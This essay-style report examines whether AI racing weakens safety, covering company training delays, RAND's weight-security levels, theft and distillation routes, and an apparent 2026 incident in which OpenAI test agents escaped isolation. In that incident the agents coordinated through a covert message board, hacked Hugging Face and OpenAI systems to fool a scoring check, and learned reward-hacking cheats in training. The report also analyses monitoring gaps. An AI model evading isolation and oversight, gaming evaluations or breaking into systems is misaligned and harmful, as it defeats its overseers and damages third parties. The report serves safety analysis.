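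Amodei then announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei wanted time to better secure the company's model weights and improve the new model's alignment, and was prepared to wait longer if progress was too slow. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and other safety projects.

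Two other delays affected models that already existed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei describing how the company paused the general release of new frontier models because the filters against misuse were not good enough. Anthropic also limited staff use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

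The pretraining delay looks like a significant sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. But the delay did not affect products Anthropic was already selling, and the company announced it less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when a reputation for care was valuable.

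These pauses count against a simple version of the second premise, in which competition always reduces care, but they don't show that competition makes companies careful. AI models had become more dangerous, which can be enough to slow even selfish firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Expecting a rival to slow down can have the same effect. That effect would fit the order of events in 2026, when OpenAI paused first and both companies then called publicly for a slower pace, though outsiders can't tell how much each decision influenced the other.

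### Does stopping help the careless?

Anthropic argued, when explaining version 3.0 of its policy, that if safety-minded companies left the race because competition weakens care, careless developers would set the pace. The Anthropic Institute made a similar point in *When AI builds itself*. According to a linkpost to that piece, a slowdown that merely lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

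Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can improve its competitors. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies then often became more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", but concedes that it works best for the leading company and that having one more strong company in the lead also speeds up the field.

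That concession matters because Anthropic's argument depends on how much a careful company speeds up everyone else by taking part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to be first to build a very powerful system, and that the chance of disaster is 10% if the careful one wins and 30% if the careless one does. The overall chance is then 20%. If the careful developer stops, it rises to 30%, so Anthropic's argument holds. But if competing makes both developers hurry and raises their chances of disaster to 20% and 45%, the overall chance is 32.5%, and the careful developer could lower it to 30% by stopping.

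In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters think, because it makes catastrophe more likely and safety research less likely to succeed. They argue that supporters also overestimate the benefits of winning, since the winner might not be able to dominate everyone else. In their view, supporters neglect the alternatives too, mainly international cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. If a careless developer would gain less from winning than people fear, a careful developer has less reason to join the race to prevent that win.

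Their argument is mainly about powerful countries, so it is only a partial answer to Anthropic. A government can negotiate with other governments and regulate its own companies. A single company can't do either, but it can work for a rule that binds all companies. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had by early 2026. Amodei took a step in that direction in his November essay, which proposes federal legislation to control the pace of development.

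Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who often criticises the leading companies, thinks Anthropic's bargain is a bad one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If even the best safety practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, improving them does not make up for the extra speed. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can lead by example from second place, which weakens the case for staying in the lead.

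The argument about careless rivals is strongest against stopping permanently. It is much weaker against a delay shorter than the company's lead, or against measures that barely slow the company down, such as encrypting stored weights. Amodei now rejects a halt to AI development but supports slowing it. Even a careful developer who fully accepts the argument therefore can't use it to justify cutting most protections.

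### What outsiders can't measure

Nobody outside these companies can yet check whether they have become more or less careful overall. The companies do not publish how much they spend protecting their model weights, how many hours people spend testing each model, or what share of computing power goes to safety. Anthropic's announcement about 100 employees is unusually specific, but the number means little unless we also know how many people stayed in their old jobs and how long the transfers will last.

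The new disclosures still leave large gaps. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and lets its regular staff read a version without redactions. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. That would give outsiders a number to check, although money and staff don't guarantee good work.

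Testing time is also hard to interpret. A company that cuts its tests from six months to one may have become careless, or may have started testing earlier versions of the model during training. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know which tests the company ran, on which version, and what it did when a model failed. Anthropic has given some outside evaluators "employee-like access", which might let them answer these questions about Anthropic, if they are free to publish what they find.

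Public information about AI companies' safety decisions is skewed. Companies announce their pauses and new security measures, but rarely disclose that they skipped a test or refused a request for computing power. Most of what is known about those decisions comes from unhappy employees talking to journalists, so a company whose staff are loyal or afraid to speak can look more careful than it is.

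## How weak security leads to theft and malicious use

AI companies don't publish what they spend to guard model weights, but outsiders can still ask which thieves a company could stop. RAND (2024) proposed a scale for rating security this way in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. The scale helps test the next two premises: that weaker security makes theft and leaks more likely, and that theft and leaks make malicious use more likely.

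### Five kinds of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation, and matches each category with a security level (SL). A company at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching category and those below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories to study the theft of research ideas.

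| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Largest operation in the category |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and dishonest employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
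| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Dishonest employees have far less money and expertise than a criminal gang, but they already have access. RAND groups the two together because stopping either takes a similar investment. SL2 does not account for insiders, and RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

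The step from SL3 to SL4 matters a great deal to frontier developers. According to RAND, the top states can mount SL4-level operations more than 100 times a year, so a developer could face one without being anyone's top target. Only a handful of operations get the resources described in the last row.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 methods that could help a thief reach the weights, in nine categories. They fall into four broad groups:

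- **Breaking into computers:** running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, defeating the system that checks them, or going around it, perhaps by finding a forgotten copy of the weights.
- **Attacking the AI system:** exploiting flaws in machine-learning software, or reconstructing a model from its answers.
- **Getting physically close:** entering a building, tapping a cable, or picking up the faint signals that computers give off.
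- **Using other people:** bribing or blackmailing staff, planting a job candidate, or tampering with a supplier's products.

Most of these methods have worked against real organisations, and some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others exploit neglect, such as a failure to install updates. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, even though the software's maker had published a fix more than two years earlier.

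The experts scored how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. Eight methods are probably beyond the first three categories but feasible for states. A company that worries only about criminals could therefore overlook these eight methods.

Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. A developer might encrypt its model weights and still have them stolen because someone left an unencrypted copy on another machine. A small cut to security spending can do disproportionate damage if it gives attackers an easy way around expensive defences.

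### Does better security prevent theft?

The third premise would fail if the best attackers could defeat any defence and weaker ones rarely tried. Some of RAND's experts believe that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Others think SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers and about the measures needed for SL1 and SL2. The premise is therefore most certain for criminals, industrial spies and ordinary insiders, and least certain for the most capable states.

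Even a moderate improvement in security can matter when there are many attempts at theft. Suppose 20 groups each try once to steal a model, and each has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Security that cuts each group's chance to 2% would lower this to 33%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a flaw that lets in one thief may let in the next, and a failed attempt may alert the company.

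All of this rests on expert judgement. Nobody has compared the number of thefts at AI companies with strong security and at those with weak security, and there are too few companies to do it well. The experts' scores are also for an attack on an average technology company with only basic defences, so they don't give the odds of successfully stealing from a particular frontier developer.

### Why the higher levels slow research

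SL1 and SL2 are mainly measures that any well-run technology company should take anyway, such as updating software quickly and requiring more than a password to log in. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also needs two independent layers of security, in case one fails.

SL4 calls for four such layers and SL5 for eight. RAND expects SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience. The company has to put preventing leaks above its other goals, and its security team needs the authority to resist other departments. At SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model, and everyone who enters the room is supervised. Even an urgent repair would have to wait if it could be done only by connecting an outside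 device.

One SL4 measure slows theft by limiting how fast data can leave the hardware. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and copying a two-terabyte model over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. At one megabyte per second, it would take 23 days, which gives the company much more time to notice. That limit would still let the company send customers more than 150,000 words a second, because text takes up so little space. But it would also stop researchers from moving large files quickly, and RAND's experts argued fiercely over whether such limits could work without severely harming legitimate use.

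They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggests that better software could ease the conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of gaps in existing standards, notes that shutting down computers to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time. A developer that expects to lose its lead has more reason to keep a training run going while it investigates a suspected break-in. The review also points out that the checkpoints a developer saves during a long run, to recover from crashes, are portable copies of the model.

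### Where companies stand

The available estimates put frontier developers at about SL2 or SL3. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work and that some others were far behind. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with the companies on security, but she presented these estimates as her own impression. She also mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

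*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* likewise places most developers at SL2 to SL3. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after a series of security lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026, puts them at roughly SL3. Its author doesn't explain how they reached this figure, so the difference from Thiergart's estimate is weak evidence that security improved between the two.

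A company could meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard without reaching RAND's SL3. SL3 covers dishonest employees, including senior researchers, but ASL-3 has made an exception for sophisticated insiders since May 2025. However, *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that by February 2026 Anthropic allowed only approved programs to run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure, and limited the flow of data out of its network. SL4 requires that limit to be enforced in hardware, but Anthropic enforced it through the network.

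Estimates might improve if auditors had precise requirements to check. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a separate one for SL5 at a July 2026 workshop. It then invited comments on its own draft framework for AI data centres until late September. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that regulators have often turned NIST's security guidance into expectations for companies.

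### What has to begin years ahead

A company can't reach SL5 within a month of discovering that a state wants its model, because parts of it take years to prepare. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) concentrate on those parts in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from March. They want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of choosing to. They are mainly concerned about developers close to automating AI research, because a rival state would have a strong reason to steal such a developer's models or sabotage its work.

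The first measures concern buildings. The draft calls for rooms with no wireless devices, almost no windows and shielding that keeps electronic signals from escaping. Entrances have two sets of interlocking doors, and nobody may be inside alone. A developer would find it hard to add all this to a data centre already full of working machines.

Secure chips also take years to develop. The draft requires AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Current commercial chips don't meet this requirement, and their makers generally don't try to protect them against physical attack. A developer that wants more secure chips has to persuade a chip maker before the design is final.

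Vetting staff may be even harder. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can check people well enough to exclude a foreign state's agents, and think the government may have to help. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that US security clearances were too slow for the industry, which relies heavily on foreign staff. She also doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to remote data centres in the desert.

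The draft might also make it impossible, with current methods, to train a single model across several sites. It would confine each group of machines with direct access to the weights to one building, and require large transfers between buildings to travel on encrypted physical drives. To limit the damage to research, it would let staff and AI models run quick experiments on a wider isolated network, away from the machines that hold the weights.

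Serving customers at SL5 is also difficult. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out designs for this purpose, but the data centres would have limited connections to the outside world and software that operators couldn't freely change. These restrictions would seriously hamper a developer that updates its products every few weeks.

These long preparation times make the link between racing and security harder to see. A developer that skips the work in 2026 to save money or time may suffer no loss until 2029, and by then no amount of money could make up for the missed years of preparation.

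### What companies have lost so far

None of the best-known recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic is a confirmed theft of weights.

| Date | What happened | What outsiders obtained | Weights copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system | Details about the design of its technology | No report of it |
| March 2026 | Anthropic misconfigured the system behind its website | Early information about its Mythos Preview model | No |
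| March 2026 | Anthropic published source code by mistake | The code of Claude Code, its programming tool | No |
| April 2026 | Unauthorised users exploited a contractor's access | Use of Mythos Preview | No report of it |
| October 2026 | Cathedral, a security start-up, broke into Anthropic's business systems | Salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and staff messages | No, according to Anthropic |
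| October 2026 | Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder | Possibly conversations about its technology | No sign of it, according to OpenAI |

The April incident came closest to the harm that premise 4 describes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began a limited release. Anthropic had restricted the model because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The group could use the model but did not have a copy, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. It could not have done so if the group had stolen the weights.

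*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to break into those systems through flaws in other companies' software. In Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a summary of a *Washington Post* story, Anthropic says it noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and blocked the agents the same day. The company also says Cathedral exaggerated what the intrusion meant for national security. Access to salary records falls well short of access to model weights, but staff messages can help a thief work out whom to bribe or impersonate.

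The OpenAI case concerns ideas rather than files. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that the company found the recorder around September 30 in one of its San Francisco offices. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials allege the engineer wanted to record sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

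Ideas are harder to guard than weights because a person can carry them out in their head. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 because of better algorithms. A stolen idea that halved the requirement again would be worth roughly eight months of typical progress. The experts they consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who give secrets away in casual conversation. Such thefts mainly help other AI developers, though, because a terrorist group can do very little with a better training method.

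Model weights have leaked from at least two developers, but both had chosen to let outsiders hold copies. The leaks therefore don't show how easily a thief could steal weights from a company that keeps them to itself. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA language model with approved researchers, and someone soon posted them online for anyone to download. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and a January 2024 leak from the French company Mistral as arguably another. No known catastrophe followed either leak. Meta openly released LLaMA's successor in July 2023, so the first leak gave the public only a few months' head start.

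The lack of a confirmed theft since then is only mildly reassuring. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of major state attacks, and advanced intruders often go unnoticed for years. Developers may also choose not to disclose thefts that California's law doesn't require them to report.

None of these incidents shows that competition weakened security either. Companies misconfigured websites long before the AI race. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, said the kind of outside software that let Cathedral in is a huge problem for everyone.

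### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can train its own model on another model's answers and so gain much of that model's ability without access to its weights. This technique is called distillation, and developers often use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, but it differs from the others because the copier may need only ordinary customer accounts.

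In January 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for the same purpose. That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which a legitimate customer might also reach. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how much each account can query a model, but a company can get around it by opening more accounts.

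Copying works better if the rival can also learn from the reasoning steps behind a model's answers, which developers often hide from customers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that the security firm Xint found in OpenAI's compaction, a process that shortens long conversations so the model can continue them. The flaw let Xint's researchers move hidden reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

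Distillation is a less direct route to malicious use than theft. The copier gets only an imitation, and still needs a capable model of its own and the computing power to train it. The developer's safeguards also give some protection, because if the original model refuses to discuss weapons, the copier gets no answers on that subject to train on. But the new model can still gain general skill at programming or science, and its owner may then publish it with few safeguards.

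### From stolen weights to harm

A thief avoids most of the cost of building a model. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, RAND's lead researcher on the subject estimated that a thief saves hundreds of millions of dollars or more, not counting staff and infrastructure.

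Using the model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated in 2024 that it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that rate, a billion tokens, or about 750 million words, would cost less than $5,000. The thief also needs to know the model's internal structure, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for a lone extremist than for a gang or a state. A two-terabyte model would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Someone with money could rent or buy the chips, though a cloud company might ask questions. But the person who steals a model doesn't have to be the one who misuses it. A disgruntled employee could publish the weights, and anybody with suitable machines could then run the model for others.

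Once the model runs on someone else's computers, most of its safeguards stop working. The filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and the systems that look for suspicious patterns and ban accounts, are usually separate programs on the developer's servers. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, similarly says that when developers publish a model's weights, people who run it on their own hardware are harder to monitor than people who use it through a website.

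A stolen model keeps its trained refusals, but the thief can retrain it to remove them, as Thiergart warned in her talk. A developer can test its model's refusals against thousands of hostile users, but it can't repair them in a copy it doesn't control.

Some models have no refusals to begin with. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes several kinds that developers keep for internal use:

- versions that help with any request, which staff use in safety tests
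- versions with extra training on, for example, biological data, which show how dangerous a model could become
- versions that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive or misbehave, so that they can study the problem

A thief who wanted to cause harm might prefer one of these to the company's best-selling product. The essay therefore argues that companies should protect riskier internal models more strongly than their public ones, with security at least strong enough to stop the state groups in RAND's fourth category. OpenAI's policy already requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach its highest danger threshold. But a small internal version might never go through the tests that would show it had reached that threshold.

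Biological weapons and cyberattacks are the harms that AI companies discuss most. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all warned that their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Their case for releasing the models anyway depended on blocking dangerous answers and keeping extremists from getting the weights. A theft of the weights would defeat both protections. A stolen model would make an attack easier, but the extremists would still need materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill.

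Cyberattacks have fewer physical obstacles, because the attacker can test and use a model's advice on the same computer. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. Many companies take longer than that to install a fix. A criminal with a stolen model could search for flaws around the clock without risking an account ban.

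### What theft adds when similar models are free

Anyone can already download a capable model. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are only some months behind the best closed ones. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), researchers say that China's enthusiasm for open-weight models is helping it close the gap with the United States. Stealing a better model therefore helps a criminal only if they need something that only the newest models can do, and they then get it some months sooner than if they had waited for an open-weight model.

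This is a powerful objection to premise 4, but its strength depends on how much AI capabilities improve in those months. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. If capability doubles every d months, a model that is g months ahead is 2^(g/d) times as capable on that measure.

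| Lead over open-weight models | Doubling every eight months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |

The table shows that a six-month lead now contains as much progress as a year's lead did at the earlier rate, so being "only a few months behind" is less reassuring than it used to be. Twice the score on a benchmark doesn't necessarily mean twice the harm, though, and a small gain could matter more than a large one if it let a model complete an attack unaided.

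A thief gets a longer lead over open-weight models by stealing a model before its release. If open-weight models match a new model six months after its release, a thief who takes it three months before release has a nine-month lead. The lead would be longer still if companies kept their best models in-house for research.

The harm from a theft also depends on what defenders would have done with the extra time. Suppose a stolen model lets a group attack hospitals' computers six months before a good enough open-weight model becomes available. If nobody would have fixed the flaws in those six months, the theft only brings the attack forward, but if hospitals would have fixed most of them, it makes possible an attack that might otherwise have failed. Limited releases such as Anthropic's rely on this logic, because they let defenders use a new model before attackers can.

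Defenders have less chance to catch up with biological threats. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that better detection and medical countermeasures take longer to build than software fixes, and says it is plausible that AI's biological abilities will soon jump as suddenly as its cyber abilities did. Six months might not be enough to prepare for either the stolen model or its open-weight successor. In that case the theft would add less to the total danger, because the successor would soon pose a similar danger.

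A single theft gives malicious users a temporary advantage, but they could keep that advantage permanently if security stayed weak. If someone stole and published every new frontier model, criminals would always have the latest version and defenders would never get a head start. The objection is therefore weaker if models leak regularly than if only one does. It would also weaken if the makers of open-weight models stopped publishing their best work or fell further behind.

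### When the thief is a state

The objection based on free models assumes that the thief wants what everyone else will soon have. A state might want an advantage over its rivals and would probably keep a stolen model secret, so terrorists and ordinary criminals would gain nothing from the theft. The state also wouldn't need much help with biological weapons, since the companies' 2025 warnings that models could help people make them concerned extremists, not governments.

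The state could use the model for espionage, for attacks on power grids and other infrastructure, and for its own AI research. A few months' advantage matters more for research than for most crimes, because better AI can speed up work on the next model. Thiergart similarly argues that if two countries are nearly level when AI begins to do most AI research, each has a strong incentive to sabotage the other's models, because a country that loses even weeks might never catch up. Good security would therefore still matter even if China's models equalled America's and there was little left to steal.

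A theft also shrinks the leader's lead, which leaves less room for safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the leader doesn't discover the theft, it may keep taking precautions it no longer has time for, until the rival suddenly catches up.

Whether spying or sabotage counts as malicious use depends partly on the target. Stealing trade secrets is harmful, but it falls far short of the catastrophes Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. Shutting down a country's hospitals or electricity would fit their description. A state's theft of a model therefore supports premise 4 most clearly when that state is already willing to attack civilians and has no comparable model of its own.

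A government that steals an AI model could also let it leak to the public, and the company that built the model would have no say in how well the government guarded it. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. In 2017, criminals and rival governments got hold of secret US National Security Agency hacking tools after an unknown group published them online. One of those tools helped the WannaCry ransomware spread to 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

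## How weak internal controls lead to loss of control

The fifth premise is that weaker internal controls make loss of control more likely. A developer might start using a model before anyone has had time to find and correct its bad behaviour, or run it in-house with poor isolation or monitoring. A stolen or leaked copy might also run on computers where nobody monitors it.

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of the known failures were in isolation and monitoring, but OpenAI had also missed signs of bad behaviour while training the model.

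### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools to work through a task on their own. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released that month. Others ran on a research model, not intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking to see the models' full abilities.

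OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they all installed software through one internal service, and some began using it as a message board. The timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first note asking other agents for a missing file | |
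| May 26 | Got onto the internet | Around this time, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some of the internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI traced an alert to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it crashed | OpenAI discovered the takeover and rebuilt the service |
| July 7–8 | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
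| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the agents |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| July 19 | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, stopped the tests and announced its involvement |

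The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

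OpenAI first said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting the message board. But they assumed the scoring system would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical".

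METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and most of their work covers July 7 to 13. They did not examine how OpenAI responded to the incident, so OpenAI is the source of most of what is known about its own failures.

### Where OpenAI's controls failed

The isolation depended too heavily on the shared service. All the agents could reach it, and it could reach the internet to download software, so an agent that exploited a flaw in it could get past both barriers. OpenAI had tested the system beforehand, and the agents used flaws that nobody had known about. But when OpenAI found that agents had taken over the service in early July, it repaired the flaws it knew of and resumed testing within two days, and the agents got back onto the internet almost immediately.

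The lack of monitoring was an even clearer failure. OpenAI already had AI systems that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says these monitors covered most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not the tests in this incident. Agents with their hacking filters turned off were under less scrutiny than agents doing ordinary programming. OpenAI could have monitored these tests even if it had to turn off the filters to measure the model's full abilities.

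OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has since used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. But even a poor monitor might have detected the attack. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of catching each of the 700 attacking agents would have caught at least one of them 99.9% of the time. The real chances were not independent, since the agents shared their methods, but a large group is still much harder to miss than a single agent.

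One team at OpenAI saw the messages and internet access in late May, and the staff who investigated the June alert found that agents were using the service as a message board. Yet the leaders who handled the crash on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They treated the crash as a security fault, fixed it and carried on. This resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

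### The damage

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took passwords and access keys, downloaded four private collections of source code and copied some internal data. They also got into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild the affected computers, replace its passwords and keys, and hire outside investigators.

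On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, on OpenAI's internal systems. They also set up connections that may have exposed part of the company's research network to the internet. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Safeguards against misuse made the break-in harder to investigate. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Stronger filters against malicious use may therefore make it harder for others to respond to a loss of control, unless the developer gives trusted defenders special access. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face such access.

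### What OpenAI changed

The pause in OpenAI's training lasted two weeks for some of its work. In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, was still on hold. The company also introduced several new controls:

- Agents doing high-risk work run on isolated virtual computers, behind two separate layers of network controls.
- Chain-of-thought monitors cover all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
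- Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
- Clearer rules set out who must respond to misbehaviour and who can stop a test.

OpenAI aims to send these alerts within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, which should let staff stop a dangerous test in about an hour. In July, the agents were active on the internet for eleven and a half days before an alert led OpenAI to them.

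Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. OpenAI introduced them partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because of Astra's abilities.

The August changes did not end the problem. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training again. OpenAI had said in August that some of its research systems still needed upgrades, so it may not yet have applied the new controls everywhere. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents in late July.

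### Whether haste or competition was to blame

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to unknown software flaws, impossible test tasks, very persistent models and safeguards that did not cover internal tests. It doesn't present haste or competition as a cause, though it does say the old controls "balanced security and utility" based on what the company understood about the threat at the time.

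A *New York Times* report from September 29 provides better evidence of haste. Marcus (2026) reproduces its opening in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives that they feared OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no new security measures.

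This is strong evidence because the newspaper saw the messages and the warning concerned the kind of control that later failed. But it doesn't show that the executives' haste caused the break-in. The model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so a launch deadline can't easily explain why OpenAI failed to monitor it. The deadline might explain more in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. It's also unclear whether the measures the employees wanted would have been ready by July.

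No source shows that competition caused the gaps. The executives reportedly mentioned a release date, which might reflect pressure from rivals, customers or investors. Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, subtitled his article "They raced ahead, anyway", but the passage he reproduces doesn't mention a competitor.

The incident does show why a race could weaken this kind of protection. OpenAI (2026) said in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* that its first emergency controls came "at the cost of research velocity". If monitoring added 20% to the computing needed for an entire training run, a 100-day run would take 120 days on the same hardware. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose more than a fifth of its lead.

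### Bad behaviour that OpenAI found too late

The research model had learned some of its misbehaviour in training. When OpenAI reviewed the records after the break-in, it found that the model had cheated more often as one of its training runs went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a high reward, which made similar cheating more likely. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during training.

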